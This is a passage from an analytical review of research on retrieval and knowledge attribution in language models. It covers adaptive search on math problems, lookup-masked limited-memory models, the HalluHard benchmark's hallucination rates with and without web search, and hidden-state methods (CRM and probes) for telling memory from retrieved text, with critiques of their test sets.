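Shakya, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on math problems. In one setup, the software searched a collection of math texts for each problem and put the results in the prompt before the model started. In another, the model could request a search while reasoning.

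| Problems | No search | Search results given first | Search on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 82.1% | 75.8% | 83.2% |
| Competition math (MATH-500) | 44.2% | 42.4% | 50.6% |

The model scored six points lower on the easy problems when given documents it had not requested. It could solve most of these problems without help. When it could choose whether to search, it did so on only 7% of the easy problems and 39% of the harder ones.

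On the harder set, searching helped in 25 cases and hurt in 25. The six-point gain in the last column must therefore have come from problems where the model didn't search. A difference in the prompt may explain that gain. On level 5 of MATH-500, the most difficult level, the model searched 60% of the time and scored 21.6%, slightly below the 23.9% it scored without the option to search.

Shakya and colleagues stress that the model was right on 63.7% of the harder set's problems when it chose not to search, compared with 44.2% when no search was available. They read this as a sign that the model can assess its own knowledge. The comparison is unfair because the model mostly skipped searching on the easier problems, where it would have done better anyway. Its choice still gives information about difficulty, since its accuracy was only about 30% when it did search (calculated from the published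 rates).

### Models trained to look facts up

Another approach is to always look up certain kinds of fact. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes models that learn to fetch factual values from a database instead of storing them.

The researchers used GPT-4o to mark up facts in a sample of text, then trained a smaller model to do the same for the full training collection. Each fact becomes a database entry with a subject, a relation and a value, such as "Hart's article", "volume" and "56". The sentence stays in the training text, with a lookup request added just before the value.

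The important step is *lookup masking*. Training normally penalizes a model for every token it fails to predict. If the model gives the volume number "56" a probability of 0.01, the penalty is −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6, and the weights change to make "56" more likely next time. Over many repetitions, the model memorizes the number. Lookup masking sets the penalty to zero for values that come from the database. The model still has to learn when to request a value and how to phrase the request, but training doesn't directly reward it for storing the value.

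During training, these models predicted held-out text better than ordinary models did. Some of this improvement is expected, because the database supplies the values that are hardest to guess. The researchers take the improvement as evidence that moving facts out of the weights makes training more efficient. This is plausible, because the model can use its capacity for other things.

This approach requires someone to run the markup model over the whole training collection and keep the database correct. The model must also look up every marked fact, including facts an ordinary model would recall easily, so it always incurs C in the cost rule. In return, the source of each looked-up value is on record, and an editor can correct the value in one place. But any fact the markup model missed can still end up in the weights. The database also holds facts about people and things rather than passages,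 so it could supply the volume number of Hart's article but not a sentence from it.

### What web search fixes

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a search tool helps in longer conversations. The benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and programming, and another model asks two follow-up questions as the user. The model under test must cite a source for its factual claims. A judging system looks for the source, reads the full text where it can, and counts a claim as hallucinated if the source is wrong or doesn't support it. For programming, it counts answers that contain an invented package or function.

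The table shows hallucination rates for the two models that the researchers tested both with and without search. These models date from late 2025 and have since had several successors.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with thinking | GPT-5.2 with thinking and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
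| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Claude's average rate and cut GPT-5.2's by almost a third. But with search, Claude did slightly worse on programming and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law.

Search eliminated most wrong references. On the research questions, the share of claims with a wrong reference fell from 39% to 7% for Claude and from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found a similar result in Thai law, where commercial models with a search tool invented almost no sections. But many claims still went beyond their sources. The share of unsupported claims fell from 84% to 30% for Claude, but only from 74% to 52% for GPT-5.2.

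For example, one model cited the real paper that introduced the SimpleQA benchmark and claimed that the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge". But the paper says that the benchmark's answers should not change over time.

The exact rates depend on the judge that decided whether a source supported a claim. It agreed with human readers on 88% of about 120 claims, while two human readers agreed with each other on 92.5%. Errors of that size could move the rates by several points, but could hardly explain why half of GPT-5.2's research claims lacked support.

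Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer appeared again later in the conversation, so one early lookup can prevent several errors. Fan and colleagues also asked short questions about obscure papers and artworks, and about invented ones. The models guessed more often, and declined less often, when the item was real. Slightly familiar names therefore seem to be the riskiest, and a model that searches only for names it doesn't recognize wouldn't look them up.

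Fan and colleagues think that some of the unsupported claims arise because the models can't open PDF files from search results. A model may then see only a paper's title and a short extract, and fill in the rest from memory. A reader couldn't tell from the citation that this had happened.

### Detecting memory behind a retrieved document

It is harder to tell whether a model used a document when the document agrees with the model's memory. Search tools often return pages that the model trained on, so an answer that matches the page could have come from reading it or from memory.

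Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, looked for a difference in the hidden states. Their method, Computational Reality Monitoring (CRM), takes its name from the psychology of telling perceived events from imagined ones. They ran each prompt twice, once with a passage from Wikipedia and once without it. At each of about 10 to 23 layers, they calculated

s = (h₁ − h₀) · v,

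where h₁ and h₀ are the hidden states at the last token with and without the passage, and v is the direction in which such differences vary most. If h₁ is (2.5, 1.0), h₀ is (1.0, 2.0) and v is (0.8, 0.6), the difference is (1.5, −1.0) and s is 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6. A simple classifier then used these numbers, plus a few measures of the output that made little difference, to predict whether the passage had been in the model's training data.

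The AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.95 for nine open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Methods based only on the probability the model assigns to the passage scored between 0.55 and 0.60.

At most, CRM detects that a model *could* have been reciting a passage from memory. Yu and colleagues say it doesn't identify the source of any particular answer. A model may have trained on a passage and still read it from the prompt, where it is available in full.

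### Does the date explain the result?

Whether CRM detects even that much depends on the passages, which come from WikiMIA, a public test set that treats older Wikipedia pages as seen in training and newer ones as unseen. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) gives the dividing dates as the start of 2017 and the start of 2023, and describes the set as suited to models trained in between. Yu and colleagues date the unseen pages to after February 2018.

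The labels are doubtful for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, which both came out in 2024. Llama 3.1's training data runs to December 2023, so it may well include many of the "unseen" pages. If a classifier still separates "seen" from "unseen" pages, it is probably detecting something other than whether the model was trained on them.

The date itself is the obvious candidate. *SoK* (2024), a review of methods for detecting training data, reports that a classifier separated the groups in WikiMIA almost perfectly using only which words each passage contained, without a language model. The most useful words included "2014", "2022" and "2023".

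| What the classifier or score uses | AUROC on WikiMIA |
|---|---|
| Probability of the passage (best of three scores) | 0.55–0.60 |
| Hidden state of the passage alone | 0.72–0.83 |
| CRM: hidden states with and without the passage | 0.71–0.95 |
| Words of the passage, without any language model | 0.99 |

The scores in the first row aren't a fair comparison for CRM because they are fixed formulas, while the CRM classifier learns from labeled examples and can pick up anything that distinguishes old pages from new ones. Subtracting one hidden state from the other wouldn't remove the dates, since much of the difference comes from the passage's content, including its dates.

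In one of several controls, Yu and colleagues replaced the unseen passages with others closer in topic to the seen ones, and the scores changed little. But a page about a 2023 election can be very similar in topic to a page about a 2014 election and still contain a year that reveals it as unseen. They also shuffled the labels, which reduced the AUROC to about 0.5, but the same would happen with a classifier that had learned dates. CRM did well on a second test set, BookMIA, but *SoK* lists that set too among those whose seen and unseen texts differ in ways unrelated to the model.

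On a third set, MIMIR, CRM scored between 0.49 and 0.55, which is no better than guessing. Yu and colleagues say the signal is hidden by a mismatch, because MIMIR takes its seen texts from the Pile and its unseen ones from Wikipedia and patents. That explanation doesn't work, because texts from two different collections should be easier for a classifier to separate. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), which introduced MIMIR, also contradicts it by referring to unseen texts from the Pile itself.

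The same paper found that more recent scientific preprints overlapped less with the training data. On average, 39% of the seven-word sequences in unseen preprints from the Pile also occurred in the training data, compared with 21% for preprints from June 2023. Methods for detecting training data also appeared to work better when the unseen texts were more recent. The researchers suspect that changing topics, new terms and the dates themselves contribute to this.

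If dates produced CRM's result on WikiMIA, we would expect its collapse on MIMIR, but that collapse doesn't show that CRM detects nothing. MIMIR's division into seen and unseen texts holds for models trained on the Pile, such as Pythia. Llama, Mistral and Qwen were trained on their developers' own datasets, which probably included most of Wikipedia, so these models may have seen both groups. If so, even a perfect detector of exposure would score 0.5. Yu and colleagues could largely settle the question by running CRM on a Pythia model with the MIMIR texts, because the labels would then be right and both groups would come from the same collection.

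### Forcing the model to use one source

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoided the problem of exposure by controlling which source was available. They chose names from Wikipedia passages and asked each model for each name in three ways, without showing it the passage. They counted a name as known if any attempt succeeded.

Researchers trained probes on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B to tell whether the model was recalling a name from memory or reading it from a passage. For known names, they removed every mention from the passage, so the model had to complete the final sentence from memory. For unknown names, they left the name in the passage, so the model had to read it.

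The best probes used the hidden state at the end of the name and had an F1 score of about 0.95 to 0.96. They still scored between 0.92 and 0.93 at the first token of the answer, before the model had written the rest. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages scored about 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording contains some useful information, but far less than the hidden states do.

This design leaves a different ambiguity. In the training examples, the model reads the name from the prompt whenever the prompt contains it, so a probe could succeed by detecting that the name is there, whether or not the model used it. Afendulev and colleagues faced the same difficulty with models' own reports about their sources.

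Brink and colleagues tried several variations to find out what the probe had learned:

| Situation | What the probe did |
|---|---|
| Known fact, unrelated passage | Reported memory in 92% of cases |
| Known fact, unrelated passage that happens to contain the answer | Accuracy fell to 72% |
| Known fact, passage that states it | Reported the passage in 87% of cases |
| Prompt contradicts a stored fact | F1 of 0.77 to 0.81 |

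The first row shows that the probe doesn't simply report that the passage was used whenever there is one. The second suggests that the presence of the answer explains only part of the probe's success. A more complex probe scored slightly higher than the simple one on the original data but dropped to 54% on this test, close to guessing.

The last row is the most convincing, because the answer shows which source the model used. If a prompt falsely places Hart's article in volume 57, a model that prints 57 must have taken the number from the prompt, and one that prints 56 took it from memory. The probe had never trained on such conflicts, yet it outperformed an earlier probe that had.

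CRM was meant to address the case in the third row, where both sources were available and gave the same name, so nobody knows which one the model used. The probe may be correctly detecting that models usually read the passage, or it may be responding to the name in the prompt. Replacing the name in the passage would show which source the model follows when the two conflict, but the model might behave differently when they agree.

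Errors were up to 70% more common when a model knew a fact but the probe indicated that it had relied on an irrelevant passage, and about 30% more common when it needed the passage but relied on memory. Many answers were wrong even when the model had used the right source.

Users have little need for such a probe to check an exact quotation, since ordinary software can compare the quotation with the retrieved page. The probe would be more useful for the unsupported claims in HalluHard, where a model paraphrases a real paper and may be adding details from memory. But Brink and colleagues tested it on short factual answers, mostly names, and report that it struggles with more natural text that has no single name to examine. The probe also labels both recited and reconstructed sentences as memory.
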